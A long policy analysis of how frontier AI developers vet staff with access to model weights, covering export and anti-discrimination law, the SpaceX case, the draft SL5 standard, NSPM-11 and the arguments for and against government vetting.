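A developer could reasonably accept less background information on the engineer from Pune if supervision is good and no one person can copy the model weights. It should be more reluctant to do so for an administrator who can turn those controls off.

### What developers disclose

AI developers have described some of these controls in general terms. When Anthropic tightened security for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it said that two people had to authorise access to the weights and that it was limiting the flow of data out of the systems that held them. In 2024, OpenAI described how it could require several people to approve access to sensitive research systems.

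Neither description breaks access down by office, so an outsider cannot tell whether an engineer in Zurich or Tokyo can reach raw weights, or who would have to approve it. Developers have some good reasons to withhold this, since a list of offices with access would help a spy decide where to recruit. But a developer could tell a regulator or an independent auditor how many people at each site can copy weights, and publish whether the number is zero. The auditor would need to ask precise questions. Microsoft's security plan described escorts, but officials still did not learn that the people being escorted were in China.

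### When the Americans are the foreigners

An independent British developer based in London would face the same problem in reverse if it had an office in San Francisco where most of the staff were American citizens who had never lived in Britain. Google DeepMind is based in London, but it is an imperfect example because its parent company is American.

A basic DBS certificate for an engineer who has just moved from Ohio to a British office would probably come back clear, as it would for a newcomer from India, because British records would contain almost nothing about either of them. The developer would need American records, but the United States has no national criminal database that private employers can freely search. Screening companies search court records, often county by county, and may miss a conviction somewhere the applicant didn't mention living. The engineer can also request her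 own FBI record and share it. If the developer uses a screening company, US federal law requires her written permission and limits how long the company can report many kinds of negative information, often to seven years.

Employers in different countries may judge the same applicant's loyalties differently. An American who spent six years at the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, would seem exceptionally trustworthy to an employer in California. To a British company, she is a former employee of a foreign intelligence agency who may give her dates of service but cannot lawfully describe much of her work. The company would probably reject an applicant with a similar gap who had worked for the Chinese government.

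The British company has reason to treat the two differently, because Britain and the United States are close allies and share intelligence. But the US government showed in June 2026 that it was willing to restrict access to frontier models abroad, and it may well be interested in a British competitor's weights. The company should at least ask the American about any continuing obligations to her former agency, as it would ask anyone else about ties to a foreign government.

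Export law would also treat an employee who is a US person differently in London than in San Francisco. British controls mainly concern technology leaving the country, so showing her a controlled file in London would usually not count as an export, but sending it to her in San Francisco could. The American rules on deemed reexports would not stop her from seeing US technology in London, because they do not apply to US persons. They might stop an Indian engineer in the same office, although the company may have vetted both employees equally carefully and learned more about the engineer.

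## The SpaceX lawsuit and the legal limits on screening by citizenship

In the United States, an employer can break the law by reserving a job for citizens, even if it wants to protect sensitive technology. SpaceX had good reason to control who saw its designs, because arms-export rules cover rockets. But in August 2023 the Justice Department sued the company, alleging that it had wrongly cited those rules to turn away refugees and asylees, people who have fled persecution and received protection in the United States. An AI developer could make the same mistake when hiring for jobs with access to model weights.

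### The case against SpaceX

The investigation began in 2020 with a complaint from a man who said SpaceX had rejected him after he revealed in an interview that he was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. Fortune's *Justice Department sues SpaceX claiming it discouraged refugees and asylum seekers* (2023) reports that a federal judge ordered the company to hand over its hiring records in June 2021.

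The Justice Department alleged that from September 2018 to May 2022 SpaceX discouraged refugees and asylees from applying and refused to consider or hire them. SpaceX claimed in job postings and public statements that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. But refugees and asylees are also US persons under that law, so they can see controlled technology without a licence. The jobs included cooks, baristas and dishwashers as well as rocket engineers. The department wanted fair consideration and back pay for the people SpaceX had turned away, along with civil penalties and a change of policy.

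Musk called the suit "yet another case of weaponization of the DOJ for political purposes", according to Michigan Public's *The Justice Department is suing SpaceX for allegedly not hiring refugees* (2023). SpaceX denied discriminating in its *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2023), part of a suit it brought against the officials handling the case. It said it had hired hundreds of non-citizens, some of whom needed special government permission. It also said that all its employees had access to controlled technology, that a single breach of the arms-export rules could bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison, and that many applicants who called themselves refugees or asylees were neither.

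These are good reasons to check an applicant's status, but they don't justify rejecting someone whose papers show she is a refugee. Citing the hundreds of non-citizens is also a weak defence, because they could be permanent residents, whom the department had not accused SpaceX of excluding.

SpaceX's figures suggest that hiring numbers alone would have been weak evidence of discrimination. Its Texas launch site received about 72,000 applications in the period, about 170 of them from people who described themselves as refugees or asylees. Across the company, about 1 percent of applications led to a hire. At that rate, an unbiased employer would hire about two of the 170 on average, and would hire none about 18 percent of the time by chance. The department's best evidence was probably what SpaceX had told applicants.

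### How the case ended

The department brought its case before Carol Bell, an administrative law judge in its own tribunal for such disputes, the Office of the Chief Administrative Hearing Officer (OCAHO). In September 2023 SpaceX sued in a federal court in Texas, arguing that the tribunal was unconstitutional. It objected to how Bell was appointed and to the rules that protected her from dismissal. It also claimed that the dispute belonged in a federal court and that the company had a right to a jury.

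On 8 November Judge Rolando Olvera halted the department's case. Under the Constitution, the president must appoint, and the Senate confirm, officials who make final decisions for the executive branch, but the attorney general had appointed Bell. Olvera thought SpaceX would probably win on this point because the tribunal's decisions "are not subject to review by the Attorney General" (quoted in LexisNexis' *Judge* (2023)). The department had issued a rule in October to allow such reviews, but Olvera halted the case anyway. He thought SpaceX would probably lose its argument that it had a right to a jury, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp v. Bell*.

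The department dropped its case on 21 February 2025, a month after President Trump took office. Bell confirmed the dismissal three days later in OCAHO's *Order Confirming Dismissal* (2025). It was "with prejudice", so the department cannot bring the same claims again. Olvera dismissed SpaceX's own suit as moot on 3 March.

Bell's order gives no reason for the department's decision. Musk was advising Trump by then, which makes the timing look political, but the department also had a practical reason to drop a case that a court had frozen for more than a year. No judge decided whether SpaceX had discriminated, so other employers cannot treat the outcome as permission to do what SpaceX allegedly did.

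### Whom the law protects

The department sued under section 1324b of title 8 of the US Code, *Unfair immigration-related employment practices*, which covers hiring, firing, and recruitment for a fee. The section bars employers from discriminating by citizenship status against a "protected individual", meaning a citizen or national, a refugee, an asylee or, with some exceptions, a permanent resident.

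Most visa holders are not on that list, so under section 1324b a developer can reject an engineer because she has an H-1B visa. But it cannot reject her for coming from India, because the ban on national-origin discrimination protects anyone who may legally work in the country. For employers with at least 15 staff, that ban comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A visa holder may also have a claim under section 1981, a nineteenth-century civil rights law that federal courts have applied to private employers who discriminate against non-citizens.

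Permanent residents lose their protection under section 1324b if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, which usually happens after five years' residence. They remain US persons under export law, but an employer can then reject them for not being citizens without breaching this section.

The two insiders had different immigration statuses when they were hired. Abdulrahman Alfozan had been a permanent resident for almost five years when OpenAI hired him, so the company could not lawfully have rejected him for lacking citizenship. Google hired Linwei Ding two years before he got his green card, so it could have rejected him over his immigration status without violating section 1324b.

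An employer can require citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. It can also prefer a citizen over a non-citizen when the two are equally qualified. The second exception does little for a developer that wants a general rule, because the employer has to compare two applicants, and a citizens-only job advertisement turns non-citizens away before any comparison.

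In 2023 the civil penalty for a first violation was between $557 and $4,465 per person. A developer that unlawfully rejected 100 people would have faced at most $446,500 in penalties, a small sum for a company that trains frontier models. The judge can also order the employer to hire those people and pay their lost wages, which could cost much more than the penalties if they are AI engineers.

The law is less clear about restrictions on people a developer already employs. Suppose it hires a permanent resident for general research and later refuses to let her work with weights because she is not a citizen. Section 1324b does not list work assignments among the decisions it covers, but a judge who finds a violation can order the employer to lift restrictions on assignments. If the developer kept her from working with weights because she was born in Iran, Title VII would apply, since it covers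 working conditions as well as hiring.

### Why export law rarely requires a citizens-only workforce

Export law regulates who may receive technology, but neither the arms-export rules nor the Commerce Department's rules contain hiring requirements, according to the Justice Department's fact sheet for employers, *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024). Employers need no licence to share controlled technology with permanent residents. For a visa holder, the employer can apply for a licence or assign work that doesn't involve that technology.

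A contract for classified work can justify a citizenship requirement, because the staff need security clearances and therefore citizenship. The Justice Department describes lawful citizenship requirements as rare and says they must apply to the specific position. An AI developer with a classified Pentagon contract could require citizenship for the team that works on it, but could not use the contract to justify the same rule for the team that maintains its commercial weights.

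An export order could change this. By one account, the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic allowed only citizens to use the company's two newest models. If a future order clearly imposed that limit, a developer could argue that the law required it to keep permanent residents away from those models. Such an order would still be a poor basis for a hiring policy, since the 2026 order lasted less than three weeks and most jobs at a developer do not depend on one model.

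A company that hires non-citizens can still break the law by the documents it demands from them. In April 2023 General Motors settled with the Justice Department after an investigation into its export checks. Until at least September 2021, GM had required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work. For almost two years it had also combined its export check with the check of each new employee's right to work, so it demanded particular documents from non-citizens, although workers may choose which valid documents to show.

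GM paid $365,000 in civil penalties. It also agreed to separate the two checks, stop asking permanent residents for foreign passports, train its staff and accept monitoring by the department. GM had not needed the passports for export purposes, because a green card already proves that someone is a US person. A developer that wants to see passports for another reason, such as checking someone's travel, should ask everyone in the same job for theirs, including Americans.

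The fact sheet recommends checking export status only for jobs that involve controlled items, and explaining to workers why the employer is asking. Employers should store the documents from these checks apart from right-to-work records. They should also avoid telling applicants, as SpaceX allegedly did, that export rules require a particular citizenship.

### What the government enforces now

The Justice Department still uses the fact sheet. In January 2026 it closed a case against a Florida staffing company that had committed to training staff with the sheet, according to its list of resolutions. But the department's main concern is now employers that favour visa holders over Americans. It relaunched the Protecting U.S. Workers Initiative in 2025 and had announced nine settlements under it by April 2026. In one, a company had used an AI tool to write a job advertisement open only to people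 with certain visas, the department reported.

Apple settled a similar case in 2023 for $18.25 million in back pay and $6.75 million in penalties, according to the Justice Department. The Justice Department (2026) announced a settlement with OpenAI in August 2026 over discrimination against US workers.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has moved the same way. Its new enforcement plan prioritizes cases about policies that prefer guest workers, according to Morgan Lewis' *Implications of EEOC's National Enforcement Plan for Employers* (2026). The commission also removed a section on citizenship discrimination from its guidance page, the National Law Review reported. However, the EEOC said in guidance from November 2025 that the ban on national-origin discrimination protects US-born and foreign-born workers equally, as the law firm Duane Morris (2026)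 notes.

A developer that excluded permanent residents today might therefore be less likely to face a Justice Department case than SpaceX was in 2023. It would still be taking a risk, because Congress has not changed section 1324b. An applicant who files a charge of deliberate discrimination can take the employer to the tribunal herself if the department brings no case within 120 days. The employer could repeat SpaceX's constitutional argument against the tribunal, but it would be defending its hiring policy at the same time.

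### California's background-check law

A developer that treats all applicants alike must still follow the rules on background checks. Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer buys a background report from an outside firm. According to Just Security, the employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the person's written authorisation, and let them request a copy of the report.

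Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer, objects to the right to a copy. He co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps American companies and universities defend against economic espionage. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) said the Act in effect prevents companies from assessing employees for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

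If an investigator learns from someone at a company in Shenzhen that an applicant secretly works there, the applicant could use a copy of the report to identify the source. Even a clean report would help a spy, because he would learn from it that his cover story had held up and which parts of his life nobody had examined.

Lyons overstates the effect of the Act, which regulates how an employer orders a report and does not forbid questions about foreign ties. A developer's own security staff can interview an applicant and weigh her answers without ordering a report from an outside firm, although California has a separate rule on sharing public records that an employer collects itself. An employer also does not have to disclose a report or get permission for it when it orders the report because it suspects the person of wrongdoing. After Google caught Ding's upload in December 2023, it could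 probably have hired investigators without telling him. The Act is a greater obstacle to routine screening, when the employer has no particular suspicion.

The right to a copy exists partly because background reports contain mistakes. An investigator may confuse two people with the same name, especially when it is transliterated from Chinese or Arabic. An engineer named Li Wei who never sees the report cannot point out that the Li Wei who runs a defence company in Chengdu is somebody else. A June 2026 letter from Check My Ads (2026) opposed a bill that would shield some firms from liability for passing on false information, even if the error was obvious. The letter is advocacy and does not measure how often reports are wrong, but a false suspicion of espionage could end a career. Secrecy would also make it easier to hide a decision based on nationality.

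Lyons wants Congress to override the Act and give technology companies federal authority to check employees for foreign influence. Just Security proposes a narrower override, limited to certain state procedures for defined sensitive AI jobs. With either change, applicants would still have some protection under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which generally requires an employer to give applicants a copy of an outside firm's report before rejecting them because of it. To keep such findings secret, Congress would have to amend that law as well. Neither proposal would make national-origin discrimination legal.

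Just Security also suggests that the government keep the sensitive findings and give the developer only a recommendation about access. The administration's memorandum NSPM-11, which offers developers help with vetting, could lead to such an arrangement. This would protect intelligence sources better than keeping the findings in a company's personnel files. But the developer would get a conclusion without the reasons, as General Groves did with Klaus Fuchs. The engineer would be even worse off unless an independent official could review the evidence on her behalf.

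### Three policies for jobs near the weights

Suppose a developer in San Francisco is hiring engineers who will be able to copy raw weights, and no law or contract requires them to be citizens. The developer could hire only citizens, run extra checks on nationals of China, Russia and Iran, or give every applicant the same questionnaire about foreign ties. The table shows how each of these policies would treat four qualified applicants.

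| Applicant | Citizens only | Extra checks for three countries | One questionnaire for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American-born engineer whom a Chinese university secretly pays | Passes without a question about the payments | Passes without a question about the payments | Has to disclose the payments or lie in writing |
| An Iranian with a new green card | Loses the job, probably illegally | Faces extra checks, probably illegally | Answers the same questions as the American |
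| An Indian engineer on an H-1B visa | Loses the job, lawfully under section 1324b but perhaps not under section 1981 | Faces no extra checks | Answers the same questions as the American |
| A naturalised American born in China | Passes without a question about foreign ties | Faces extra checks only if the developer counts birthplace or former nationality, which would probably be illegal | Answers the same questions as the American |

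The citizens-only policy is the easiest to run, and it would keep out some people whom a foreign government could pressure through relatives. But it is clearly unlawful as a hiring rule in this case, because it excludes permanent residents, refugees and asylees. The developer could reduce the legal risk by accepting all US persons, but it would still lose engineers on visas, and neither version of the policy would screen American insiders.

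Extra checks on citizens of named countries let a small security team concentrate on the governments it fears most. The developer might argue that it is distinguishing by citizenship, which Title VII does not itself forbid. A court could still find national-origin discrimination if the policy singled out people from particular countries in practice. Title VII has an exception for security requirements that the government imposes on a job, but a developer's private policy would not qualify. A foreign service that knew which countries were on the list could also recruit someone from a country that wasn't.

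The single questionnaire is legally the safest of the three policies, and it covers the most people. Lyons's example of a scientist on a Chinese salary is Charles Lieber, an American chemist at Harvard, whom neither of the other policies would have flagged. The developer would need to keep any export-licence check separate from the questionnaire.

The same form can still lead to unequal treatment. Rejecting everyone with close relatives abroad would exclude far more immigrants than Americans, and Title VII can forbid a neutral rule with that effect unless the employer shows that the job requires it. The developer should therefore investigate particular answers and decide each case on what it finds. It can deal with missing records by asking anyone who has lived abroad in the past ten years for extra references, including an American who spent six of those years in Shanghai.

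The security drawbacks are the time required and the risk of false answers. If 50 people worked near the weights, an extra two-hour interview for each would take 100 hours, which a developer can easily spare. Checking the answers would take longer, and many of the leads would turn out to be harmless family ties. Without that checking, the questionnaire would not catch an engineer who lied, as Ding did to Google's investigator.

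## The SL5 standard and government help with vetting

A developer that asks every applicant the same questions about foreign ties still has to decide how thoroughly to check the answers for each job. The draft SL5 standard, written with help from security staff at several AI companies, sorts a developer's jobs into five levels, with stricter checks at each higher level. It expresses doubt that a private company can vet people at the top level well enough on its own. In June 2026 President Trump told government agencies to offer AI companies help.

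### RAND's five security levels

The standard takes its name from a scale in RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights. RAND ranked a developer's defences by the strongest attacker they would probably stop, and described each class of attacker by its staff, time and budget.

| Level | Attacker the defences should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
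| SL2 | A professional making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on an ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the most capable state agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

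SL3 covers an employee who steals weights for himself, while at SL5 an intelligence agency may be helping him. The agency can prepare his cover story and coach him for interviews. A $10 million bribe would take 1 percent of its budget.

A later RAND report extends the scale to research ideas, which can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. It notes that most frontier developers may already take many of the measures the lower levels require. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice does not reach SL5, the top level, and that AI systems will probably automate much of AI research before any developer reaches that level.

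The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group founded in March 2025. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of its voluntary standard, version 0.1, and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. The group wants developers to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

### Five levels for staff

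The draft gives every job a Sensitivity Level, or SenL, from 1 to 5. The level depends on the job's access to "covered models", the ones a developer has decided need SL5 protection, and to the systems that keep them secure. The developer reviews the levels every year. The draft describes the access only for levels 1 and 5, because a separate document, the SenL Framework, defines the levels in detail.

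| Level | Access | Checks before access | Monitoring and rescreening | What the employee must accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Ordinary company systems | A disclosure form and baseline checks | Periodic criminal checks and account audits; rescreening every 18 months | A non-disclosure agreement and monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Left to the framework | The form, with checks that deepen as the level rises | As for SenL-1, with rescreening at least as often | As for SenL-1 |
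| SenL-3 | Left to the framework | As above | Closer monitoring | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Left to the framework | Also interviews with the employee and her references | Closer still | Also giving notice of travel, and two-person approval for some actions |
| SenL-5 | Custody of weights, and unescorted entry to secure areas | As for SenL-4 | Intensive monitoring; rescreening every 13 months | Also special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving |

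Thiergart and colleagues call the form a "Private SF-86", after the long questionnaire for American security clearances. The company checks the answers against any sources it can lawfully use. The engineer who lived in Vietnam until she was 24 would list her addresses and jobs there on the form, but only the interviews at the upper levels might help the company confirm them.

Everyone fills in the form, even at SenL-1. The company therefore already has some history on an employee who later moves to more sensitive work, but it also collects a great deal of private information about people who could do little harm. A company in Zurich would have trouble justifying the full form for a receptionist.

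Rescreening every 13 to 18 months is much more frequent than the government's old cycle of five to ten years, but it might still have been too slow to catch Linwei Ding. If Google had checked him just before a Chinese company approached him in June 2022, his next check would have come in July 2023 at SenL-5 or December 2023 at SenL-1, after he finished his year of uploads in May 2023. If he had been halfway through the cycle when the company approached him, his next check would have fallen between about New Year and March 2023, before he finished uploading.

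In addition to scheduled rescreening, the draft requires a company to rescreen anyone who moves to a higher level or whose monitoring raises a concern. The company also needs an insider-threat team of staff from computer security, physical security, legal and human resources. Such a team might have connected the alleged warning signs in Abdulrahman Alfozan's case at OpenAI.

### Placing three jobs on the scale

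An office administrator who orders supplies would be at SenL-1. If she also issued door passes, the company might place her higher, because the pass system helps protect the models.

A researcher who queries unreleased models is harder to classify. Her access seems to fit SenL-3 or SenL-4. She cannot take the model itself, but the draft standard also protects the model's answers.

The draft's building rules could mean she needs SenL-5. Any computer with a network connection to covered models must be in a "Red Zone", a sealed and shielded area built to government specifications for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Anyone below SenL-5, including people at SenL-4, must be escorted there by a SenL-5 holder throughout, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times.

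A researcher who spends eight hours a day questioning a covered model would therefore need either a constant escort or the top level of vetting. A developer with 200 such researchers would have to employ many escorts or put most of its research staff through checks designed for a few custodians of weights. Many of these researchers would be foreign, so the difficulty of vetting them would affect a whole department instead of a handful of jobs. A later version of the standard could avoid this by letting people at SenL-4 work unescorted in rooms that connect to a model but not to its weights.

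The escort rule's second weakness is that it does not require the escort to understand the visitor's work, although it does specify the escort's clearance and require a log of what the visitor does. Microsoft's escort system had the same flaw.

An engineer who can move weights belongs at SenL-5, but she could not move them alone. Two people must approve any operation on weights, and at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. Thiergart and colleagues consider this rule particularly important because private vetting may miss a skilled spy. The weights stay in a "Weight Enclave" within a single building, and hardware limits how much data can leave over the network.

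### Citizenship, foreign ties and overseas offices

The draft does not reserve any level for US citizens. It reproduces a passage from the US standards agency NIST that mentions citizenship and nationality as possible criteria for screening outside suppliers' staff, but the draft's own guidance assigns those workers a SenL like everyone else.

The SL5 standard deals with foreign ties through the duties that begin at SenL-3, which also apply to Americans. Ding's post at a Chinese company would have counted as a second job, and Alfozan's alleged messages with a Saudi royal would presumably have counted as a foreign contact.

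The draft does not define "foreign contact", a term that is hard to apply at an international company. For an engineer from Pune, it could cover her parents, her school friends and many of her colleagues in the London office. If she reported them all, the security team would have a long list of harmless contacts.

Thiergart and colleagues have not worked out how to treat missing records, and they list "screening equivalency standards for non-US citizens and international offices" among their open questions. A developer that adopted version 0.1 would have to decide for itself what to accept in place of a Japanese police certificate that it cannot get. This is a serious gap because many AI researchers come from abroad, but leaving the question open is more honest than declaring two different checks equivalent, as the State Department did with Britain's basic check.

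The draft allows an SL5 network to connect several sites, so an overseas office could in principle join. The office would have to build a Red Zone to American specifications and find enough local staff at SenL-5 to keep two people in it. It is also unclear whether employers can lawfully do the monitoring under California and Illinois privacy law, so a developer may face legal trouble at its own headquarters even if it has no overseas office.

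### Company vetting or a government investigation

A developer can vet staff in its most sensitive roles itself or get help from the government. Thiergart and colleagues describe the sensitivity levels as the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of a clearance system. But they call private vetting "inherently limited" and ask readers for evidence on whether it can ever be enough for SL5.

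Their doubt is reasonable. A company can confirm a degree, interview a former manager and notice odd behaviour at work, but it cannot search intelligence files, ask an allied government what it knows, or break a foreign service's codes, the method that led investigators to Klaus Fuchs.

Thiergart and colleagues mention three ways to involve the government, and each would affect foreign staff differently.

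If a company had a classified contract, the agency could sponsor clearances only for the Americans working on it. The clearances would therefore improve checks on the people the company can already check most easily.

Under an information-sharing arrangement, an agency could warn the company about an employee, but the company would still make the vetting decision. A warning could reveal that a foreign intelligence service had recruited an employee of any nationality, which no questionnaire would uncover. As with the indices check at the national laboratories, a search that found nothing would prove little about someone who had recently arrived in the country.

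Congress could also create a new background investigation for people with access to unclassified weights. This would probably take the longest, but lawmakers could include non-citizens from the start, let investigators seek records from allies, and give employees a right of appeal.

### What NSPM-11 offers

Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. Most of it concerns how the armed forces and intelligence agencies buy and use AI. Under section 4(c), the secretaries of war and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency must develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the effort as voluntary in its summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

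"Assisting with personnel vetting" is one of several activities the partnerships "may include", along with others such as sharing intelligence about threats, staging mock attacks on AI systems and improving security at data centres. Officials could therefore meet the deadline with a partnership that involved no vetting.

The memorandum does not specify what help with vetting would involve. An agency might search its files for an employee's name, carry out a full investigation, or just train a company's own interviewers. The memorandum also does not mention non-citizens, so officials could comply with it whether they helped vet a French engineer on a visa or limited their help to Americans. Just Security argued in July that this help would be most valuable for foreign employees, because it could let them keep working on frontier models.

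The 120 days ended on 3 October. The memorandum does not require agencies to announce the partnerships, name the companies or publish any terms. It also called for a classified annex, due a month before that deadline. An agency could therefore be vetting a developer's staff without outsiders knowing, and the lack of an announcement would not prove that agencies had failed to act by the deadline.

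A foreign employee whose company had a partner in government would still need to know whether that agency vets non-citizens, whether it asks her home country about her, and whether it tells her employer which years of her history it could not check.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish

The three companies have published more about controls on access than about the checks a person must pass to get it. In July 2023 all three promised the White House that they would give access to unreleased weights only to staff whose jobs require it, and run programmes to detect insider threats. The promise did not include a standard for screening.

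Anthropic and OpenAI have described rules for approving access. But the security standard that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was not meant to stop insiders who already had access to the systems that process weights, or could request it. These are the employees whose screening matters most. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's scale to recommend stronger security as models become more dangerous, but a RAND level is a goal for the whole company, and applicants can't learn from it what to expect. The Ding prosecution revealed some of Google's actual practice.

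Frontier AI companies have only recently begun to advertise openly for counter-intelligence staff, according to research by Revelio Labs reported in The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. OpenAI, which put the former NSA director Paul Nakasone on its board in 2024, has been looking for a senior investigator with counter-intelligence skills. Anthropic has a former deputy director of the CIA and a former NSA cybersecurity chief on an advisory council, and has advertised for an engineer to track sophisticated attackers.

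These appointments show that the companies take spying seriously, but council advisers do not interview job applicants. Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, a former CIA officer now at the consultancy Control Risks, told the newspaper that companies in the sector "still have a long way to go".

The contributors listed in the SL5 draft also include security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former security chief at Google DeepMind. Thiergart and colleagues caution that a contributor may not endorse all of the draft, so the list is not evidence that any of the three companies follows the standard.

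A developer could publish much more without helping a spy. It could state which kinds of check it applies at each level of access, how often it repeats them, and whether it uses the same ones in every country. A foreign intelligence service could already guess most of this, but a regulator or an applicant could use it to see whether the company treats people alike.

### Proposals for a larger federal role

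After Alfozan's arrest in October, Amy Kremer of Humans First and others wanted the government to do more. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published on 30 November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued that the federal government should treat the security of frontier developers as a national responsibility rather than "a private business decision".

If a foreign government steals a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, much of the damage will fall on hospitals, banks and others who have no say in the developer's security budget. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore probably spend too little on vetting.

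In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 report, made a similar proposal earlier for a national programme to prepare for SL5, covering hardware, software, buildings and personnel. The programme would give companies and the government the option of SL5 without requiring them to adopt it straight away. For vetting, it could pay for trained investigators and agreements with allies before anyone urgently needed them.

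Without Congress, a president can direct agencies to share information and to investigate people who consent. But the president cannot set aside California's law on background reports, the ban on national-origin discrimination, or European limits on what an employer may ask in Dublin. A federal programme that vetted staff everywhere on the same terms would need US legislation and agreements with foreign governments.

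Two bills before Congress in August had aims other than helping developers vet staff. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as requiring transparency, independent audits and security testing. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. An audit could expose a weak vetting programme, but it would not give a developer the government records it lacks.

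### The case against government vetting

Government investigations can be slow, and a contested clearance can take more than two years. If a developer requested investigations only after deciding to adopt SL5, it could finish its secure rooms within six months and have too few people allowed to work in them. People who have lived abroad would probably wait longest, because investigators need more time to find their records. The developer could then end up choosing Americans for sensitive work just because their results arrived first.

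Officials could also misuse the power to vet. Under Section 3(b) of NSPM-11, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memo's policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that this covers companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Many people see the clause as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. An administration that wanted to punish a developer could do so more quietly by taking months to vet its researchers while quickly approving a rival's. This would be hard for outsiders to prove, since officials could say that a file was complicated.

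De Mooy's criticism of another programme, the government's plan to review frontier models before release, suggests a partial remedy. The White House has kept that plan secret. De Mooy accepts that such reviews are reasonable, but wants published thresholds, time limits, clear outcomes and someone accountable for them. She points out that export rules have long stated publicly how strong encryption must be before controls apply, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Agencies could likewise publish the grounds for refusing an AI engineer and a deadline for deciding, and still protect their sources.

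Developers would also lose some independence. The staff with the closest access to a model often include those who test whether it is safe to release. If the government can remove them, it can influence the people who might advise against a sale to the Pentagon. The company may also hesitate to refuse an official request while fifty of its engineers are waiting for approval. An independent British developer would have more reason to worry about letting the US government decide who works in its San Francisco office.

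Supporters can answer that a developer infiltrated by a foreign intelligence service has lost more independence than one that accepts help from its own government. This is a good argument for vetting the few people who can copy weights, but a much weaker one for vetting a researcher who only queries models, because the company can log and limit her queries.

For employees, the most serious objection may be the lack of an appeal. NSPM-11 creates no rights enforceable against the government. A contractor's employee who is refused a clearance can at least argue his case before an administrative judge, although American courts have generally declined to review the merits of such refusals since a Supreme Court decision in 1988. An AI engineer might never learn that her employer had received an unfavourable recommendation about her. The employer would also be in a difficult position, because Title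 VII's exception for government security requirements might not cover a recommendation.

Mistakes would be common even if the agencies were careful. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agency searches its files for 2,000 employees, two of whom work for a foreign intelligence service. It identifies one of the two but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other employees, or about 20 people, perhaps because of a shared name or a harmless relative. The company would receive about 21 warnings and, without the evidence, could not tell which one was correct. Most of the people wrongly flagged would probably have foreign ties, since intelligence agencies hold more information about foreign contacts than about ordinary life in the United States.

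An independent review could catch some of these mistakes. Britain has a Security Vetting Appeals Panel for government staff and contractors who are refused security clearance or lose it. Job applicants cannot use it, so a version for AI developers would have to accept appeals from applicants too if it were to help an engineer who has just arrived from abroad.
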